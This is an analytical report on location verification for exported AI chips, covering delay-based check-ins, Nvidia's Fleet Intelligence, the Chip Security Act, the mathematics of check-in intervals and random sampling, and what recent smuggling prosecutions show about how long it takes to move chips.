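# Offline operation and check-in intervals in AI chip location verification

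## What a location check-in shows, and who now requires one

Location verification for AI chips checks, after a sale, whether an advanced processor is still roughly where its export authorisation allows it to be. Most proposals rely on periodic check-ins, in which a chip proves its identity and approximate position to a verifier over a network. The verifier is whoever runs or relies on the checks (a chipmaker, an accredited auditor or a government agency). It receives no information between check-ins, and a chip that its owner has switched off or unplugged from the network cannot check in at all. How much these gaps matter depends on how long they last and what happens when a chip misses a check-in.

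The demand for such checks comes from US export controls on AI chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) gives the usual rationale for the controls, which is that the chips are critical to building AI systems, from chatbots to specialised models that could help someone craft a biological weapon. Presidents Biden and Trump both tightened the controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, can license a sale to a particular destination but has little means of tracking the chips afterwards. A customer may buy from Nvidia, from a server builder such as Dell, or from one of many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that, under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders are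 not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them, meaning to move them to a place or user that their authorisation does not allow.

There is no agreed estimate of how many chips are diverted. The firmest figures come from criminal cases, though an indictment is only an allegation. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Star, put the chips in one group of prosecutions at more than $160 million. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites the short-seller Culper Research, which alleges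 that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, partly through illegal diversion. Short-sellers profit when a share price falls, so that figure needs independent support. The letter also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as claiming that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

Inspectors could settle some of this by visiting data centres, but visits are expensive and BIS is small. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for it in fiscal 2027 would be enough. Visits can also fail. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro shipped real servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. The technical proposals therefore start with a cryptographic key in the chip, which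 is much harder to copy than a sticker.

### A delay-based check-in, step by step

A chip could in principle report its own position by GPS, to within 3 to 100 metres. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne advise against relying on GPS alone, because it is cheap to fake and its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. They favour a method based on message delays, which has a precision of only 10 to 1,000 km but relies on the physical limit that no message can travel faster than light.

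The exchange begins with attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and state. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number and measurements of its firmware with a private key stored in the hardware, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid signature shows that a particular genuine chip has just responded and that its firmware matches a known version, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

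Next comes the clock. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The chip cannot compute the right answer before the challenge arrives, so the elapsed time has to cover the journey out, the chip's own processing and the journey back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the whole exchange takes R milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server, in kilometres, is

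d = 200 × R / 2

Bends in the cable, queues at routers and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen R. As long as the traffic goes by fibre, the chip may therefore be much nearer than d but not farther, and each extra millisecond in the exchange adds 100 km to d.

Finally, the verifier compares the result with a chip registry, which might list each chip's serial number, its buyer and the site or country where it is supposed to run. It then checks whether the circle of radius d around the landmark server includes the registered site, and whether the circle also includes any forbidden territory. If the chip replies to several landmark servers, it must be somewhere in the overlap of their circles.

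Brass and Aarne work through a case with measured network delays for Japan and China. Suppose a chip is registered in Tokyo and the landmark server is in Osaka. A message from Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way, which puts the chip at most 933 km from Osaka. Shanghai is nearly 1,400 km from Osaka, and a message would need close to 7 ms to travel that far even through a perfectly straight fibre, so a chip in Shanghai could not have produced the Tokyo reading. A message from a chip that really is in Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which puts the chip at most 4,848 km from Osaka.

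The slow reply places the chip within a circle of 4,848 km, which contains both Tokyo and Shanghai, so it doesn't establish whether the chip is in Japan or China. A badly congested line in Tokyo could produce the same result. Although a fast reply can show that a chip is where it should be, a slow one is therefore at most a reason to investigate further.

To learn more from the timings, IAPS suggests recording the normal delay for each site and investigating sudden shifts, but cautions that a change in internet routing can also shift the delay. The paper warns about dark fibre (private lines without the usual congestion), on which messages travel faster than on the public internet. Dark fibre is a problem for any scheme that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but it should not affect a bound computed at the full speed of light in fibre, which already assumes the best possible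 line. The stricter calculation requires landmark servers fairly close to the chips they test, and the paper leaves open where to put them. It estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

A check-in shows a chip's location only at the moment the chip responds, so the Tokyo reading doesn't show where the chip was during the following hour. The chip also needs power and a network connection. A chip in a crate or a warehouse produces no reading, and neither does one in an air-gapped cluster, a group of computers with no outside connection. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based verification as highly effective and would use it as a first line of detection, but they also acknowledge that it offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. They describe its information as "near-real-time", which is true only while the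 verifier keeps sending requests and the chip keeps responding. How long a chip can go unobserved therefore depends on the check-in interval, the longest time the scheme allows between two successful check-ins.

IAPS compares check-ins by AI chips to the registration of mobile phones, when a network checks each handset's identity number and can turn away phones reported stolen. A phone has to join a network to be of much use, so its owner cannot easily avoid the check, but an AI chip can train a model with no outside connection. Whoever holds the chip can therefore decide whether it ever checks in again, unless it stops working without fresh authorisation. Nvidia insists that its GPUs have no feature that would let anyone disable them remotely.

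### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working scheme is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia first described it in December 2025 as an optional maintenance aid, a software agent that customers would install on their own machines to watch for overheating, faults and wasted capacity. Reuters revealed the location function. According to the report in The Star, an Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location about as well as other internet services can. Nvidia added that the data flow is read-only, so its servers cannot write anything back to the chip.

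The service reached general release in May 2026, free of charge and with an open-source agent. According to Nvidia's release post, the agent sends data on utilisation, power, temperature, memory and network errors, and the configuration of the host machine. The service also runs an integrity check, which is attestation in the sense above. The GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with certificates held on the device. The agent then forwards them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest chip generations in the post, support this check. The older Hopper chips can send telemetry but cannot attest.

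The identity half of a check-in is well documented, but the location half is not. The release post does not describe a timed exchange with a landmark server. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, written for an early version, users assign machines to "compute zones" that stand for a data centre, a state or a country. From version 1.4.1, the agent manages the zones instead, according to the release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. Neither document explains how the service would catch a false location. Nvidia has not made clear whether an auditor would receive a place name on a dashboard or a physical upper bound on distance, which are very different kinds of evidence.

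Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists the agent's default intervals. The agent exports health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours. None of these is a location-check interval. The operator can also change each of them, which suits a maintenance tool better than an enforcement tool.

The service shows when each machine last checked in, marks machines as offline and charts the share that were online over the past ten days. Customers can set it to remove long-offline machines from view automatically, but these machines still appear in inventory reports. Customers can also request a report digitally signed by Nvidia. An auditor who saw such a report could spot a machine that had stopped checking in. The release notes describe no consequence for a machine that does so.

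Nvidia made this voluntary tool a condition of business in two stages. It first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that participation otherwise remained voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

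On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented the tool as a way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance, and that it will keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* specifies that the location information is for US government audits. The timing was partly political, since Huang was about to appear before Congress. BIS had also just introduced rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a Malaysian hub, told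 Martin that it would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped its customers win approval.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, the company's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs on hundreds of thousands. The Fleet Intelligence figure counts chips whose owners agreed to report, and those are presumably the least likely to have gone missing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) similarly says that the figure indicates how widely the tool has spread but doesn't measure how well it works against diversion.

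TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date for the requirement nor the method of geographic verification. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* observes that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties either. The company also has not stated how often a location check must succeed, or how long a neocloud may go without one before anyone acts. Nothing Nvidia has published establishes whether a neocloud that loses its connection for a week would face a phone call, an inspection or the loss of its next chip order.

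### The Chip Security Act

Congress may add a legal requirement to Nvidia's commercial one. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the original bill would have required chipmakers to include location-verification technology in their products before exporting them. Every newly exported AI chip covered by that draft would therefore have been able to check in.

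The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 on 26 March 2026 is looser. It gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, lists the options as facility inspections, companies' own declarations and ping-based location signals. Rehman reads the text as letting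 Commerce choose among the options, any one of which is enough. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment.

If that reading is right, the bill could become law and Commerce could fully implement it without any chip ever performing a check-in.

Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that the deadlines are longer than in the May 2025 version and that "periodic" does not mean "unannounced", so an operator who knew the date of an audit could prepare for it. The second objection seems fair as a reading of the definition, which does not set an interval or require audits to be unannounced. It is weaker as a prediction of how audits will work, because nothing in the quoted wording stops Commerce from ordering them at random.

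The bill would also require chipmakers to pass on credible information about possible diversion, and Commerce to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. Its operative sentence requires only verification, not a kill switch, so a chip that reported its position and kept working after a missed check-in would comply. That distinction matters for sales abroad as well as for enforcement. By December 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator had already called Nvidia in for questioning about possible backdoors, and the company responded publicly, "There is no kill switch."

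The feasibility of the ping-based option is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him the opposite in technical discussions. His account is second-hand and comes from an interested party. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. But the company had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, so a basic version is hard to call infeasible. The objection that the mandates are untested is stronger, at least where an owner is trying to deceive the verifier.

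By the autumn of 2026, the Chip Security Act's passage depended on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared the NDAA passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate version already included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Two days later, Newsroom America reported that lawmakers were still considering whether to include the three. The Korea Times account looks better supported, since the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had just spoken of chip provisions "currently in the Senate version" and promised to work to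 keep them in the final bill. The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Politico wrote that lawmakers on the committee "want" the measures in the year-end package, so on that date the Chip Security Act was part of a Senate draft and not yet law. If Congress enacted the March text in December 2026, the one-year deadline would fall in December 2027. Until Commerce acted, an operator would have to check in only if Nvidia's terms of business required it, or if BIS had made it a condition of a particular export licence.

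## The check-in interval and the time a chip is unobserved

Neither Nvidia's requirement nor the Chip Security Act specifies how often a chip must check in. Published proposals are not much more precise. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, would have BIS "periodically" ask exporters or end users to run a check, but don't suggest an interval. The effect of any interval is easy to calculate, though, because it depends on only a few lengths of time.

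Let T be the check-in interval and G the grace period, which is the extra time after a missed check-in before any consequence follows. The detection delay is the time between a chip leaving its authorised site and the verifier having grounds to act. The verifier may have those grounds without knowing where the chip went. For example, IAPS counts a chip as suspicious if it used to report its location and has stopped.

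In an alarm-only design, a missed check-in alerts the verifier but leaves the chip working, so someone still has to find and recover it. Preventing a diversion, rather than only detecting it, requires the chip itself to stop. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. Each time the chip passes a check, it receives a short time lease, which is permission to run until a set time. The chip stops computing when the lease runs out, even if the owner has cut the radio link. The team has tested the timing only in simulation and leaves the length of the lease to whoever sets the policy. T + G is the longest wait for an alert in an alarm-only design, and with a lease of the same length it would also be the longest a chip could keep running after its last check-in.

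### Chips that leave for good

Suppose a chip checks in on day 0, and an evader removes it u days later and never lets it check in again. The next check-in is due on day T and the grace period ends on day T + G, so

detection delay = T + G − u

The delay is longest, at T + G, if the evader leaves just after a check-in (u = 0). If the departure is unrelated to the schedule, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, so it averages T/2 and the delay averages T/2 + G. With an interval of 30 days and a grace period of 14 days, the maximum delay is 44 days and the average is 29. These figures are illustrative, as are the probabilities that follow, because no export rule sets the interval or the grace period.

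Smugglers who plan ahead can pick their day, so the 44-day figure applies to them. The average is a better guide to thefts, or to shipments whose dates depend on something else, such as when a buyer pays.

Shortening the grace period G by ten days cuts both the maximum and the average delay by ten days, while shortening the check-in interval T by ten days cuts the maximum by ten but the average by only five. But G can't be zero, because honest chips miss checks too. Rajaraman and colleagues set their time limit so that about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late, and they flag a chip only if it has missed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. They calculate that if honest misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a million per 1,000 checks. A chip that stops replying would reach nine misses within nine checks, which takes up to nine hours if the checks are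 hourly and up to nine weeks if they are weekly.

The delay also depends on how often someone reads the results. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a scheme for detecting malware on small embedded devices. Each device measures its own software at one interval, and a verifier collects the measurements at another, usually longer, interval. On average the newest measurement is half a measurement interval old, the same half as in T/2, but malware goes undetected until the verifier collects the measurements. If an auditor saw only a quarterly report from Fleet Intelligence, a chip that disappeared just after one report could go unnoticed for about three months, however often the software ran its own checks.

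The comparison with malware is limited because a chip can't exchange timed messages with a landmark server while disconnected. It therefore has no location history comparable to the memory measurements that a disconnected device can keep taking and report later.

### Hiding the date of a check

An evader gains by knowing the schedule, so the obvious response is to keep it secret. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) calculates how much this helps in a simple case. A plant operator intends to divert material, and an inspector can visit once during the year, before a complete inventory at the end of it. The operator tries to maximize the delay before detection, and the inspector tries to minimize it. If the inspector always comes on the same date, the operator can either start at once or wait until the visit is over, and the better option delays detection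 by at least half a year. If the inspector instead randomizes the date optimally, the expected delay falls towards 37% of the year as the number of possible dates grows.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, restate an earlier result by Diamond for a visit that can happen at any moment. The expected delay in detecting a violation is 1/e of the period, or about 37%. The inspector never visits after the first 63% of the period, because the final inventory is close enough by then. They extend the model to inspections that sometimes make errors. If the visit misses a violation 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm, their formula gives an expected delay of about 45%.

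For a 30-day check-in interval, these results mean that one extra check on day 15 would leave a planned diversion undetected for 15 days, while an extra check on a random day would reduce the expected delay to 11 days, plus any grace period in either case. The gain is modest, and with a random check the delay could be much longer than 15 days.

The models also assume that the operator doesn't know whether the visit has already happened. That seems doubtful for AI chips, since the operator runs the network that carries the challenge. After the extra check, the operator would know that the rest of the interval was free of checks. The verifier can avoid this by timing each challenge independently of the last one, so that a chip that has just answered is as likely as any other to be challenged in the next hour.

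### Chips that come back

A fixed schedule is weakest against a temporary absence, in which someone takes a chip to an unauthorised site, uses it there and returns it before the next check. A ten-day absence, including travel, fits between checks 30 days apart, and an operator who knows the dates could repeat it in every interval without missing a check-in. With a 14-day grace period, the chip could stay away for almost 44 days and check in late, although the verifier would record that it was late.

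Carpent and colleagues describe the same weakness in their field, where malware that knows the measurement schedule can enter a device and leave undetected between measurements. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) argues, more pessimistically, that successive measurements always leave gaps, and that detection is guaranteed only if the gaps are too short for even the fastest intruder to enter and leave. It considers this impractical for malware, and finds that random intervals don't guarantee detection either.

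Detection is much more likely for chips, which have to be physically moved there and back. A fixed weekly check with no grace period would catch every ten-day absence.

Random timing becomes useful when the interval is longer than the absence. Suppose challenges arrive independently at an average rate of r per day. The chance that none arrives during an absence of A days is exp(−rA), so the chance of catching the absence is

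1 − exp(−rA)

If challenges come at random times, averaging one every 30 days, the verifier has a 28% chance of catching a ten-day absence, whereas a fixed 30-day schedule would never catch one that the operator had timed to fall between checks. Over five such absences, the random schedule has an 81% chance of catching at least one. Averaging one random challenge a week raises the chance of catching a single absence to 76%, but a fixed weekly check would be certain to catch it. A verifier that can check at fixed intervals shorter than the shortest worthwhile absence therefore doesn't need random timing for this purpose.

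*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same formula in a proposal for detecting forbidden AI training. Each chip would save snapshots of its memory at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap the contents beforehand. With an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days.

Purely random challenges have no maximum interval. Even at an average of one a week, about 1.4% of 30-day periods would contain no challenge, and a chip permanently moved at the start of such a period would go unnoticed until after it ended. Carpent and colleagues suggest drawing each interval at random between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit caps the time between challenges. The lower limit should be short, since it guarantees an evader that much time without a challenge after every check.

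### The response deadline

The 76% figure assumes that the chip has to answer immediately. In practice a scheme would probably allow some time, because the chip might be under repair or the site's connection might be down. If the chip has D days to answer, a challenge that arrives in the last D days of the absence is harmless to the evader, who will have the chip back before the deadline. Only challenges in the first A − D days count. For an absence longer than the deadline, the chance of catching it is therefore

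1 − exp(−r(A − D))

and for a shorter one it is zero. For a ten-day absence, this gives the following results:

| Response deadline | Chance of detection at one challenge a week on average | Average gap between challenges for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None (D = 0) | 76% | 3.3 days |
| 2 days | 68% | 2.7 days |
| 7 days | 35% | 1 day |

A one-week deadline undoes more than half of the gain from random timing. If a challenge arrives on the fifth day of the absence, the answer is not due until the twelfth, two days after the chip returns on the tenth. The verifier could compensate by sending a challenge once a day on average, but this would burden everyone else more.

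The situation may be worse than the table suggests, because the formula assumes that the evader keeps to a planned ten-day absence. An operator who learned of the challenge could instead bring the chip back early. If the deadline were longer than the return journey, the operator could do this every time, and the verifier would never detect an absence of any length. The useful upper limit on D therefore depends on how quickly someone can move a chip.

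Avellar and Grunewald apply this reasoning to a different kind of check, the random return request. The verifier picks a chip by its serial number, and the owner must ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that the short deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. An electronic check-in should need even less time, since a chip that is powered on and connected can answer in a fraction of a second. Any extra days only allow for outages and maintenance.

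Carpent and colleagues faced a similar problem with devices that can't always stop work for a measurement. They consider letting a device postpone an interrupted measurement to the end of a longer window, but acknowledge that malware could cause the interruption deliberately. The verifier would then need outside information or a policy to decide which postponements to accept.

### Sampling a fleet

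A diversion on any scale involves many chips, and the verifier does not have to check all of them to discover it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adopts a method from Shavit under the name "diversion detection inspections". Inspectors name a random sample of the chips that are supposed to be at a site, and the operator has to produce those particular chips. The same sampling works with electronic challenges. If a fraction m of the chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

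1 − (1 − m)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires about 300 checks.

Fleet size matters if the evader wants a fixed number of chips, even though it does not appear in the formula. Fifty chips are 5% of a fleet of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a fleet of 100,000, and finding one of them in the larger fleet would take about 6,000 checks. Shavit's figures show the same pattern. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run as large as the one for Google's PaLM language model, he would need to inspect about 29 chips a year from a fleet of 1,000, but nearly 3,000 from a fleet of 100,000. He is looking for traces of training rather than missing chips, but both searches are for a small group of chips within a larger one.

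All of these probabilities assume that a chip which is somewhere else will fail its check. If the evader could produce convincing false replies for half of the missing chips, the chance of discovery with 60 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. If the evader could do so for all of them, no number of checks would help. The allegedly fake servers in the Super Micro case suggest that some operators would try. Shavit doesn't expect attestation alone to withstand a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access to the chip, so his inspectors would also examine the sampled chips for signs of tampering.

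The draws must also be independent. Checking six chips in each of ten racks would be cheaper than checking 60 chips scattered around a data centre, but if the evader had removed whole racks, all six checks in a rack would give the same result. The verifier would effectively have made only ten draws, and the chance of finding a 5% diversion would be about 40%.

Finally, a random sample can include only the chips on the verifier's list, so an owner with unrecorded chips could pass every inspection. Shavit would therefore track ownership from the factory onwards.

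## How long it takes to move chips

A shorter check-in interval does not help find a chip diverted on its way to the data centre. Such a chip may never check in, even if it has been on the verifier's list since it left the factory. The interval matters only for chips that have started checking in. An operator may later ship those chips away for good, or move them and bring them back before the next check.

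For permanent removals, a shorter check-in interval means an earlier alert. Whether the alert comes early enough to stop the shipment depends on the moving time t, the time from unplugging a chip at one site to running it at another. If T + G is shorter than t, the verifier learns that the chip is missing before anyone can use it elsewhere. If T + G is longer, the chip may already be running at its new site. A temporary absence involves two moves, so the chip can run at the unauthorised site for at most T − 2t days between two punctual check-ins, and not at all if T is shorter than 2t.

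The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 are the best public evidence of how diversion happens, though many rest on allegations that no court has tested.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

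Prosecutors have not published the time between delivery and re-export, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. An order in another case priced 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips if each server held eight. The real number may well be lower, because some of the servers in the scheme contained the newer and more expensive B200. This estimate shows roughly how much hardware the alleged route could carry in about three weeks, but not how long each server took.

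The buyer may have had nowhere to run so many servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases meant to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre capacity. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection, including some for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and reused some of those for a Commerce Department inspection that December. By then, if the dates are right, the servers shipped in the spring had been gone for about seven months.

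Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware also reports that a Thai company received the servers and that they ended up with Alibaba, which denies it.

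### Other prosecutions, and Megaspeed

The shipment with the best-documented dates is from the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty. Hsu travelled to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect chips he was buying. The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and then went on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The 13 days from inspection to export don't include the onward journey or installation. Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China.

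Hsu bought his chips from an American supplier and had acknowledged in writing that they could not leave the country without the required licence. A check-in rule that applied only to declared exports would have missed them, unless Nvidia had also built the mechanism into chips sold in the United States. The related complaint against Fanyue Gong raises the same problem. EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, which carries the prosecutors' release, describes straw buyers who allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company.

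Greg Lui, whose company sold the 27 servers, was arrested on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the whole alleged scheme at more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list for the order showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and that "soon after", an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

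Other alleged schemes used similar routes. Four men arrested in November 2025 allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. US officials blocked their attempts to send ten supercomputers and 50 H200s, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men*. In a separate complaint, the Justice Department accuses three people of a conspiracy, dating from May 2023, to order servers for China in the names of Thai companies. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges over 130 servers containing about 1,040 Nvidia B300 chips, at eight per server. Focus Taiwan reports eight defendants in *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), while Stan (2026) reports nine in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*.

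None of these accounts describes chips that a data centre installed, ran for a while and then shipped away. Erich Grunewald, one of the two researchers behind the near-term verification proposals, describes a similar pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He says a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them and sends them to China, after which the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of chips reached China in three months, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports.

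The prosecutions are not a random sample of chip smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. Investigators may also find new servers, which leave invoices and shipping papers, easier to trace than chips that an overseas operator resells after a year of use. Still, the known cases give little reason to think that shorter check-in intervals alone would have stopped them.

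The closest publicly known case to a dispute about installed chips involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Tom's Hardware reports that the nonprofit C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, and that the United States and Singapore have been investigating it for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang defends Nvidia's dealings with the company and says Nvidia has "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. Even if that is true, a count only shows where the chips were on the day it was done.

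In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia terminated the company's data-centre contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that capacity could power about 45,000 chips. Any chips running there would have had to move, and they would have stopped checking in while in transit even if the move was lawful.

### Estimating the moving time

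None of these cases gives a complete moving time, but it can be roughly estimated from its parts. The ranges in the table are assumptions, not measurements. They are for a cluster of 4,000 chips in 500 servers, moved by ordinary commercial handling from somewhere like Malaysia to southern China, with power, cooling and network equipment ready at the destination.

| Stage | A few servers by air (days) | Cluster by air (days) | Cluster by sea (days) |
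|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and packing | 0.5–1 | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Freight, including waiting and handling | 1–4 | 3–10 | 10–25 |
| Customs | 0.5–3 | 1–7 | 2–10 |
| Reinstallation and testing | 0.5–2 | 10–30 | 10–30 |
| **Moving time** | **2.5–10** | **19–62** | **27–80** |

Flying takes up only a small part of the time needed to move a cluster. At about 130 kg each, 500 servers weigh 65 tonnes before packing, which one large cargo aircraft could carry. Removing and installing the servers takes longer. The table assumes that crews remove between 33 and 100 servers a day and install between 17 and 50. A cluster also needs a destination with several megawatts of spare power, and if that isn't ready, the move could take months.

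The cluster totals assume that each stage finishes before the next one begins. An operator who shipped in batches could have the first servers running in China while the last were still in their old racks, so an individual chip might move almost as fast as it would in a small shipment. That would suit someone who wanted to run many separate jobs, but a large training run that needed all 4,000 chips would have to wait for the last batch.

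With a 30-day check-in interval and a 14-day grace period, an evader who moved a few servers just after a check-in could have them running at least 34 days before the alert. Weekly checks with a two-day grace period could still take nine days to raise an alert, and a small consignment would probably have arrived by then. The same weekly checks would expose the move of a cluster at least ten days before all of it was running. The authorities could stop the servers at the border only if the alert came before the first batch left the country and someone had the power to act on it.

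When check-in dates are staggered, a verifier can notice a large removal sooner than a small one. If 500 servers have check-in dates spread evenly over 30 days, about 17 are due each day. After a sudden mass removal, the first missed check-ins would come within a day or so, even though any one server might not be due for a month. The verifier's policy determines whether it acts on those first misses at once or waits for the grace period to end.

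### Would evaders shuttle chips between check-ins?

The obvious way to exploit a long interval is shuttling, in which an evader brings the chips back for each check. This is physically possible for a small consignment. If the servers take five days to move each way and the interval is 30 days, they could run at the unauthorised site for 20 days of each cycle. With a weekly interval, they could not run there at all unless the moving time fell below three and a half days. A cluster that takes 19 days to move could not make the round trip in 30 days, but a 90-day interval would allow up to 52 days of use.

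Moving a server back for each check-in is expensive even when the timing works. With the five-day move each way and the 30-day interval, the server is idle for ten days in each cycle. If its $280,000 price is spread over four years, that idle time wastes about $23,000 a year. If freight and handling cost $1,000 a trip, 24 trips add $24,000, bringing the total to about a sixth of the purchase price every year.

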